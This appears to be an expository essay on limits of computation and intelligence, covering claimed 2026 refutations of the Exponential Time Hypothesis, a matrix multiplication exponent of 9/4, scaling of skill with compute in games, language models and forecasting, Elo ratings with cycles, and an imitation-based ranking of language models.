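The exponential time hypothesis is stronger than the belief that P and NP differ. A method that solved 3-SAT in $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would refute the hypothesis, but would still not run in polynomial time. Computer scientists have used the hypothesis to derive limits for hundreds of other problems, so such a method would put all of those limits in question.

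OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, found by one of its internal AI models, and Anthropic published another at almost the same time. Anthropic's paper names its model Claude as the only author and states that Claude found the algorithm without human intervention, according to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). Both algorithms count all the settings that satisfy a list of rules, which also reveals whether there are any. As Brunner and colleagues report, they do so in

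$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for any $\varepsilon$ it eventually falls below $\varepsilon n$, and the hypothesis is false.

Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, verified a slightly weaker theorem than the one in OpenAI's paper. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the checked theorem, which is about counting the solutions of formulas whose rules each involve at most a fixed number of switches, such as three. The theorem gives an exponent of order $n (\log\log n)^2 / \sqrt{\log n}$, where the paper has $\log\log n$ without the square, and shows that the computation needs only polynomial memory. This exponent still grows more slowly than $n$, so the checked theorem refutes the hypothesis.

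The proof was harder for people to read than for Lean to check. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. Impagliazzo and Paturi joined a group led by Ryan Williams of MIT that produced a clearer version before OpenAI released the proof.

### Why the new algorithms save no time in practice

The exponent falls below $\varepsilon n$ extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the $O$ were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new methods would take $2^n$ steps for 65,536 switches, as many as there are settings. The panel would need $2^{256}$ switches, or about $10^{77}$, to bring this down to $2^{n/2}$ steps, and $2^{65{,}536}$ switches to bring it down to $2^{n/16}$.

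Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where this slowness comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the rules into a network in which a string of bits links every pair of nodes, and each node holds a table of numbers. To get the answer directly, a computer would have to go through every way of filling in the strings, multiply the matching table entries, and add up the results. The algorithm instead computes this sum by adding and subtracting the values of simpler networks, which each take less computation to evaluate. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure.

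Each repetition squares the number of nodes the algorithm needs and divides the exponent for each bit by about 1.4. Halving the exponent therefore takes two repetitions, which raise the number of nodes to the fourth power. An algorithm that starts with 16 nodes needs 65,536 after the first halving and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ after the second.

Majdoddin, who worked with Claude models, also calculated how large a problem must be before the algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods. For 3-SAT in general, the problem must have about $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ switches. His own improvements lower the estimate to about $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$, a number with 2.6 billion digits. In a more favourable case, with as many rules as switches, they lower it from $2^{33{,}858}$ rules to about $2^{420}$. Even that list could not exist, because at one bit per rule it would need more than a million times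 the $10^{120}$ bits that Lloyd estimates the observable universe can hold if gravity can store information. OpenAI's algorithm overtakes the earlier methods only on still larger problems.

Better engineering can't close this gap. Majdoddin shows that no algorithm with the same grid design can gain for general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ switches, whatever its constants. A useful version would need a different kind of construction. The refutation therefore hasn't reduced the computation needed to solve any 3-SAT problem that could physically exist. It did weaken the evidence for a limit, because experts' 27-year failure to find a method of this kind turned out to be a poor guide to whether one existed.

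### What remains of the hypothesis

Most of the limits that depended on the hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues recommend going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ steps, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. This would rule out a running time of $2^{n^{0.99}}$, for example. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent eventually exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$.

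Replacing the old hypothesis with the 1990 one changes little for the travelling salesman problem. For cities on a flat map, with straight-line distances, the old hypothesis implied that the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. The 1990 hypothesis implies that it must grow faster than $n^{0.49}$, or any other fixed power below one half. With 10,000 cities, and ignoring constants, the bounds are $2^{100}$ and about $2^{91}$ steps.

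Some other problems do become easier in theory, such as placing as few guards as possible at the crossroads of a town so that every street has a guard on at least one end. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the new algorithms solve this problem in subexponential time, but for many problems whose solution must form a connected network, it is not clear that the speed-up applies. A natural way to express that requirement as rules about switches uses about $n \log n$ switches for $n$ points, and the extra switches cancel the gain.

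The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because the new algorithms are far from polynomial. It also doesn't affect the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, which needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time methods, even ones that occasionally make mistakes. But that assumption is also a conjecture. A conjectured limit describes what people have failed to do so far, and a more capable agent might succeed.

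### A limit with a proof

Matrix multiplication has a limit that no agent can overcome, however intelligent it is. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. If both matrices have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the product has $n^2$ entries and the ordinary method uses $n$ multiplications for each, or $n^3$ in total.

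In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger matrix can be cut into four blocks, which the method treats as single numbers, and each block can be cut up in the same way. The saving repeats at every level, so the number of operations needed to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices grows only as about $n^{2.81}$. Researchers call the smallest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be less than 2, because the product has $n^2$ entries, and many expected it to be exactly 2.

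Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, tells how the question was settled within two months. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. Other researchers soon proved the same bound in their own ways and extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out an algorithm that achieves it. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, the progress looks like this:

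| Result | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best result by 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 100 million |

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent can't go below 9/4. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could repeatedly compress a certain kind of network, one that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would shrink these networks below the minimum size established by a separate theorem, so no such algorithm can exist.

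Lean has checked that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. OpenAI's paper also covers algorithms that divide. Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent when there are infinitely many numbers to work with, as in ordinary arithmetic.

Unlike the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the paper also gives a minimum for every input size. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million. The minimum is weak for small matrices. For the 2-by-2 case it is only three, while Strassen's method uses seven multiplications. Maier does not expect the result to change practical computing, because a lower exponent does not necessarily make a program faster at the sizes people use.

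No amount of intelligence can get below this minimum, because the theorem covers every sequence of arithmetic operations that produces the product, including those nobody has thought of. Gwern's replies still apply to whatever the agent wanted the product for. For example, the agent may only need to check a claim that a given 10,000-by-10,000 matrix is the product of two others. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to do this. The agent multiplies the second of the two matrices by a random column of numbers, then multiplies the first matrix by the resulting column. If the claim is true, multiplying the supposed product by the original random column gives the same answer. Each check detects a wrong product at least half the time, so 20 checks miss it less than once in a million. One check takes at most 300 million multiplications, fewer than computing the product requires.

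## How much ability extra computation has bought in experiments

Theorems about hard problems describe how much computation the worst cases require, but not how much better an agent gets at an ordinary task with ten times as much computation. To find that out, researchers have to vary the computation and measure the skill. One of the cleanest experiments of this kind used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board until one connects their own two sides.

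### From random moves to perfect play in Hex

Hex can be played on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder without changing the rules. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so other programs can be measured against perfect play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, had them play about 700 million games, and gave each version an Elo rating, with perfect play set at zero.

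With very little computation, the networks played no better than chance. Past a certain point, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until it levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. The slope was the same on every board, but adding one row and one column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9-by-9 board takes about 118,000 times as much as a 3-by-3 board. Even so, training a nearly perfect player for the 9-by-9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card.

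Jones compares the result to a much simpler game, in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation and the highest number wins. If one player draws 10 numbers and the other draws 20, the highest is equally likely to be any of the 30, so the second player wins two-thirds of the time. Skill at Hex might similarly come from having a larger pool of strategies to pick from, though Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports part of the pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, where ratings also rise with the logarithm of computation.

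A Hex program can also use extra computation while it plays, to search more possible continuations before each move. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much searching. A network with the extra training could examine 30 positions per move and play as well as the original did with 450. Once the search is down to a single position, more training can't reduce it further. Each network's rating also levelled off as its search grew.

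### Records from chess, Go, weather and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same relationship in historical records from five fields.

| Field | Gain for each tenfold increase in computation | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | Average error smaller by 1/3 °F | 22 |
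| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 5 |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 |

In every field, each equal step of improvement required multiplying computation by the same factor. A chess program with ten times its rival's computation would score about 80% of the points, and a second step of the same size would require a hundred times the rival's computation.

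Some of these figures are weak. Five data points can't establish the shape of a curve. The oil figure comes from only one company because the researchers had too little data for two others and distrusted the data for a third. A success rate also can't rise by 43 points more than twice, so that line must eventually flatten.

Differences in computation account for 88% of the variation in the chess programs' ratings, but this figure includes some of the effect of better software, because later programs had both better software and faster machines. Thompson and colleagues give evidence that software mattered, noting that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him in a match while running on a supercomputer. The slope of 242 points is more trustworthy than the 88%, because Deep Blue's designers had estimated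 a similar gain of about 200 points for each tenfold increase in their machine's speed.

### Training and thinking time in language models

Developers of language models also spend computation both on training and on use. After a model has learned to predict text, they often train it further by reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours measuring what this buys. They describe the share of problems a model solves after computation $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

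$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The model starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. It has made half of its total gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts by solving 20% of the problems, its ceiling is 60%, and $B$ is 1. It solves 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% with three times as much computation, and 56% with nine times as much. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

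The ceiling depended on the method. On 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling, $A$, from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models also had higher ceilings, and some methods that led with little computation fell behind with more. A plateau in one of these curves therefore shows the limit of a particular model and training method, and other methods can still do better on the same problems.

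A plateau is also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with one that rises forever by the same amount for each tenfold increase in computation. Both fit the measurements almost perfectly, because the plateau appears only at more computation than most training runs use. In mathematics, the curves gave reliable predictions for up to twice the computation already used, which is far too small an increase to show whether there is a ceiling.

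Thinking time also has diminishing returns. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models of 32 billion parameters on 60 competition mathematics problems, allowing between 500 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. With 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2% and 24.8%. Each further 500 tokens helped less, and beyond 12,000, additional tokens reduced accuracy. Each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the score, so a few problems could account for a small decline.

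The gain from extra computation also depends on the kind of task. *GIM* (2026) measures models at several thinking settings. In spatial and intuitive tasks, moving from low to medium raised ability by 0.42 on the test's scale, but moving from medium to high added only about 0.12. In logical reasoning, the two steps added 0.31 and 0.26, and in tasks with many constraints, the second step helped slightly more than the first.

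Much larger token budgets can still produce results when many agents share the work. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, more than ten million times the 12,000 tokens at which the two smaller models peaked. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. However, one success doesn't show how many of those tokens were necessary.

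### Perfect play in chess

No program plays provably perfect chess, so the top of the chess rating scale has to be estimated. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, used the chess program Rybka 3 to judge how much value human players lost per move on average, and fitted a line relating this loss to their ratings. On that line, a player who lost nothing would have a rating of 3571. But Rybka's own judgments define what counts as a loss, and a stronger program would find mistakes in Rybka's choices.

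Regan supports the figure with an argument about draws. If a grandmaster rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect player, the grandmaster scores 1% of the points, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 Elo points. Perfect play therefore can't have a rating above 3600. The argument is sound, but the one game in fifty is a guess. One draw in 500 would put the limit at 4000. Friedel (2026) also expects ratings to stop there in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*. He reasons that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a strong enough player can always avoid losing. This explains why there would be a ceiling, but he doesn't calculate that it would be at 4000.

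A perfect player's lead over someone who moves at random is limited, because the random player will sometimes play a perfect game by chance. With about 35 legal moves in each position and 40 moves in a game, this happens in about one game in $6 \times 10^{61}$. If such a game earns a draw, the perfect player can be at most about 25,000 points ahead. A limit therefore certainly exists, but it could be much higher than the usual estimates.

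By July 2021 the program Stockfish had a rating of 3547, which is 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's best and close to Regan's figure for perfection. Stockfish was not necessarily nearly perfect, though, because most games near the top are draws, and a draw shows little about who is stronger. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in February 2019, Stockfish won 10 games against Leela Chess Zero, lost 9 and drew 81. In their final two years later, it won 14, lost 8 and drew 78. The second score corresponds to a lead of about 21 Elo points. Counting only the games that somebody won gives a lead of about 97, although 22 games are too few for a precise estimate.

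Correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, has the same difficulty. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) explains that stronger players draw more often, and that those games gave the international federation's Elo-based rating system little information. The federation commissioned a new rating system in 2021.

Ratings can also stay the same when all players improve, because they only compare players with one another. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) finds that the draw rate in human classical chess rose from about 24% before the Covid interruption to about 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. Players rated 2000 now draw about as often as players rated 2144 did before. If more draws mean better play, human players improved substantially without gaining rating points. A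 change in who was playing could also have raised the draw rate, but the rate stayed higher until at least late 2023, long after over-the-board chess had resumed.

### Limits to forecasting

The rules of chess limit how well anyone can play, while the limit in forecasting is how predictable the world is. The average error of American temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computation, reducing the error to 2 °F would take a thousand times as much computation. A billion times as much would reduce it to zero, which is impossible, so the gain from each tenfold increase must eventually shrink here too.

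Extra computation must bring diminishing gains in weather forecasting because the weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in the atmosphere today grow into large differences later. Suppose an error in the initial measurements doubles every two days. Measuring everything a thousand times more accurately would then extend the useful forecast by about 20 days, and another 20 days would need another thousandfold improvement. Computation can't make up for missing measurements. Forecasters can run the same model many times from slightly different starting points, which may take 50 to 100 times as much computing. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

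Nobody knows the corresponding limit for politics, business and other human affairs, but people and machines are now almost tied at forecasting them. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems (bots) on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. A team of all 274 bots did worse, trailing by 12.08 points. Four professionals individually finished ahead of every bot.

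Metaculus warned after the spring contest that failing to detect a difference does not establish a tie. The contest had 99 questions, so the professionals' true lead could plausibly have been anywhere from −2.37 to 4.87 points.

Even an exact tie would not show whether the forecasters had reached the limit. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a 70% chance of happening. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, the lowest possible. Two people who both forecast 70% would tie, and neither could improve, but two who forecast 60% and 80% would also tie, at an expected score of 0.22, and both could improve.

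Comparing individual forecasts is more informative than comparing total scores, because two forecasters who had both reached the limit would give the same probabilities. In spring 2026 the professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. The teams evidently disagreed often, so at least one of them had not reached the limit.

A tie can also result from copying market prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a second near tie, with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI system anchored to betting markets moves with them even when they overreact. Good Judgment sells forecasts by forecasters with such records and admits that its comparison is small, but the objection is reasonable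 because a bot that only repeated the market price would match the market without any forecasting skill.

### Computation as a unit of intelligence

If skill rises so regularly with computation, computation might serve as a measure of intelligence, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed for language models. He compares this to measuring wealth in dollars, which works well within one country at one time but poorly across centuries. Similarly, he uses neuron counts to compare related species, and the number of arithmetic operations spent on training to compare models within one family. He doesn't claim that either count can be used to compare a person with an elephant or a chatbot.

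*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a related measure, an agent's *intrinsic performance*, which is the smallest amount of training computation that would produce an equally good agent. This measure has the form of a ratio scale, but if someone finds a training method that needs half the computation, every agent's intrinsic performance halves even though no agent has changed.

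Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012 has fallen by about a factor of three each year. They multiply this gain in efficiency by the growth in hardware and spending to get "effective compute", which grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, ability would rise steadily each year even if it grew only with the logarithm of effective compute.

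However, a single multiplier may not be enough to describe the gains from better algorithms. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution, and added estimates from other research. They could account for a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that matter more as models grow. An older type of network called an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer, the type behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the largest amounts of computation used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

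These extrapolations start from networks of at most 29 million parameters, so the largest factors are uncertain. But the measured change from 7.9 to 29 shows that no single rate converts computation on one design into computation on another. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they can explain to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, whereas Genewein and colleagues credit many small ones.

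Barak's proposal allows for this, since he applies the unit only within one family, but it has problems there too. He argued that a language model's intelligence comes almost entirely from learning to predict text, which took more than 99.9% of the training computation at the time. Reinforcement learning has since grown, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero it used 3.75% as much computation as learning to predict text. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the same amount of reinforcement learning on the same model led to different results depending on the method, so computation predicts skill well only when the method stays fixed too.

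Sunehag proposes comparing systems by their *grasp*, the performance each can reach at every budget of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. One system has the better grasp overall only if it performs at least as well as the other at every budget. If one chess program plays better with a second per move and another plays better with an hour, neither has the better grasp overall, and which one ranks higher depends on the time allowed.

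## Ranking agents by contests between them

Computation measures skill well only within one family of systems trained by one method. Contests can compare agents of any kind, because two players can play chess whatever they are made of. Nobody has to weight environments or know what perfect performance looks like. The difficulty is turning the results of many contests into a ranking.

### From comparisons to ratings

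In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone described how to build a scale from comparisons alone. Suppose judges look at handwriting samples two at a time and say which is better. Thurstone assumed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, and that these impressions vary around an average in a bell curve. The closer two samples' averages are, the more often judges disagree about which is better, so the share of judgements in favour of one sample indicates how far apart the averages are. A share of 84% means that the averages differ by one standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and a share of 98% means that they differ by two.

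Arpad Elo's chess ratings apply the same idea to players, whose form varies from game to game. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the usual formula for the chance that player A beats player B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 200 points higher, the power of ten is about 0.316, so A's chance is 1/1.316, or 76%, which is odds of about 3.2 to 1. Every further 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or 91%.

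After each game the loser gives points to the winner, and gives more if the result is a surprise. With a maximum of 32 points per game, which is common, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat, so the gap stays at 200 if that player wins 76 games in 100.

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero. Equal gaps in rating mean equal predicted odds, which makes this an interval scale as long as the formula fits the results. Jones could set zero at perfect play in Hex because a perfect program existed to play against, but most contests have no such reference point.

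A rating also has meaning only within the group of players that produced it. If two chess clubs never play each other, we can't use a rating of 2000 in one to predict how its holder would do against a 2000 from the other. A few matches between the clubs would connect the two scales, but no match can connect a chess rating to a Go rating.

### Cycles and the choice of opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Elo's system gives all three the same rating, so it wrongly predicts an even match for each pairing, when the same move always wins.

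The problem gets worse when there are more agents of one type than another. Suppose three hypothetical programs are called Rock, Paper and Scissors. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock, each in 90% of their games. If two more copies of Scissors join and everyone plays everyone else equally often, Rock meets three opponents it usually beats and one it usually loses to. Its rating settles about 120 points above that of Scissors and 241 above that of Paper. The formula then predicts that Rock will beat Paper 80% of the time, although it wins only 10% of those games.

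Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that final ratings depend on the schedule of matches unless the true win rates fit the Elo formula exactly. Their proof uses schedules that link the players without any loops. For example, if Rock plays only Paper, and Paper also plays Scissors, then Paper ends up 382 points above Rock, and Scissors 382 above Paper. Scissors ranks first under this schedule, but leaving out a different pairing puts a different player first.

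They also prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected. Ratings tend to stay near those values even when the game has many cycles, so stable ratings are not evidence that skill in the game is transitive.

Elo's system can get the order wrong even when there are no cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games Are Transitive, Not Additive* proves this for some simple games. Suppose Ann beats both Bob and Carl 60% of the time, while Bob beats Carl 95% of the time. Ann should rank first, since only she has the edge over everyone else. But if all pairs play equally often, Bob wins 67.5% of his games and Ann only 60%, so Bob gets the higher rating. Vadori and Savani (2024), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, reply that Elo ratings do preserve the order if one first transforms the win rates suitably.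 A transformation that turned 60% into 90% and 95% into 91% would give Ann the highest rating. But it would also discard most of the information about how heavily Bob beats Carl, and the size of such gaps is the main thing an Elo rating adds to a plain ranking.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Any table of win rates can be split into a part that a ranking explains and a cyclic part, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues first convert each win rate into the rating gap that would predict it. A player's rating is the average of their gaps against all players, including a gap of zero against themselves. For any two players, the difference between their ratings is the ranked part of their gap, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

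Suppose Ann beats Bob 76% of the time, which corresponds to a 200-point rating gap, and Bob beats Carl equally often. A ranking would put Ann 400 points above Carl, but she beats him only 64% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 100.

| Pair | Gap from results | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann over Bob | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob over Carl | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Carl over Ann | −100 | −200 | 100 |

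The best ranking puts the three players 100 points apart. Each player also has a 100-point advantage over the next in the cycle. If the cyclic part is small compared with the ranked part, a single number per player describes the contest well. In pure rock-paper-scissors, the ranked part is zero.

Cycles also occur among serious players. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from the development of AlphaGo, the Go program that later beat the best human players. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second won every game against an older program called Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

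Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program $i$ two more numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and predicted results from

$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

instead of from the rating difference alone. One can think of $x$ and $y$ as a position on a map of playing styles. Three styles spaced evenly round a circle each gain the same advantage over the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. This formula named the right favourite in all three pairings. With 16 extra numbers to describe 28 pairs of programs it was bound to fit more closely, but the cycle is there in the results whichever formula one prefers.

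They also propose Nash averaging, a rating that ignores duplicates. It models two people who each pick a program at random to play for them, in proportions that the other can't exploit. A program's rating is its average advantage against this mixture. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, three copies of Scissors would split the third of the mixture that a single Scissors would get, so adding copies doesn't change any ratings. A drawback is that if one program beats all the others, the mixture consists of that program alone, and every other program's rating depends only on how it does against that one.

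Comparing agents with Alexander's ultrafilters rules out cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) by discarding any measure of how much better one agent is than another. Contests keep that information but can produce cycles, so a single ranking of the contestants may misstate who beats whom.

### Contests of imitation

Skill at Go is weak evidence of an agent's other abilities. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a person questions a hidden partner on any topic and tries to work out whether it is a human or a machine. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a contest between any two agents that can exchange messages.

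To compare agent A with agent B, the experimenter makes one copy of B the judge. The judge talks to a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a copy of A with instructions to imitate B. The judge then guesses which it was. A ranks at least as high as B, written $A \ge_\varepsilon B$, if

$$P(B \text{ guesses correctly}) \le \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin that the experimenter chooses. If A ranks at least as high as B but B does not rank at least as high as A, then A ranks strictly higher.

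*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) argues for this definition on the grounds that if B can't tell A's imitation from the real thing, then A can do everything B can do, as far as B can judge. Computer scientists treat pseudorandom numbers the same way. If no practical test can tell them from truly random ones, they are just as good for any practical purpose.

The qualification about B's judgement matters because a judge that always guesses "another copy of me" is right exactly half the time, so every agent ranks at least as high as that judge, however capable the judge is at everything else. Mitropolsky was also wrong to assume that any two agents would be comparable. Two agents that each see through the other's imitation are not comparable, like the sprinter and the swimmer.

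### When imitation gives a transitive ranking

The ranking isn't always transitive. This may seem surprising, because if A can imitate B, and B can imitate C, it seems that A could imitate C by imitating B imitating C. But suppose all three are cooks. A knows only about food. B knows about food and wine but asks other cooks only about food. C always asks about wine. Then A can fool B, and B can fool C, but A can't fool C.

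Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the ranking is transitive under conditions that exclude such cases:

- When B is the judge, it sometimes tells its partner to imitate C, and from then on it questions the partner as C would.
- B is a close match for C in the role of judge.
- A does at least as well when it imitates C directly as when it imitates B imitating C.

How well A can then imitate C depends on how nearly each condition holds. If B passes on the instruction in a share $\zeta$ of its conversations, the margin for A against C is

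$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{\zeta} + \beta + \gamma + \delta$$

where $\alpha$ is the margin for A against B, $\beta$ is the margin for B against C, $\gamma$ measures how far B is from judging as C does, and $\delta$ is the chance that the third condition fails. If B passes on the instruction in one conversation in ten and the other four quantities are all 0.01, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.13. C could then spot A up to 63% of the time, even though each step on its own was almost undetectable.

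Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current language models meet these conditions. Fewer conditions are needed if one outside agent judges every contest, because the cook's problem arises when the judge changes. But the ranking from a single judge depends on which judge is chosen, much as Legg-Hutter scores depend on the reference machine.

An agent can also fail for lack of a single fact. Suppose every copy of B stores the same password and, as judge, asks for it. If A has never met B, it can't answer, even if it surpasses B in every other way. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore define a second version of the test, in which A may first interview a copy of B. A can then ask for the password and go on to imitate B perfectly. But A would still fail if B kept the password from strangers, and whether the test can be protected against subtler tricks is an open question.

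### The test on nine language models

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran the test on nine language models available in spring 2026. Every model judged every model, including copies of itself, in 25 to 40 trials per pairing, for a total of 2,160 trials. A model's fooling score is the share of its imitations that the judges accepted. Its judging score is the share of its own guesses that were right, with copies and imitators weighted equally. The overall score is the average of the two. The last column gives each model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a leaderboard based on conventional tests.

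| Model | Overall | Fooling | Judging | Leaderboard rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 8 |
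| Ministral 8B | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 9 |

The two orders differ only in that two pairs of neighbours are swapped, which is remarkable for a test that contains no questions of its own. But the agreement is for the average score. GPT-5.4 was by far the best imitator, with Claude Opus accepting all 40 of its imitations, but as a judge GPT-5.4 was barely better than chance because it usually guessed that its partner was an impostor. It recognised a real copy of itself in only 7 of 39 trials.

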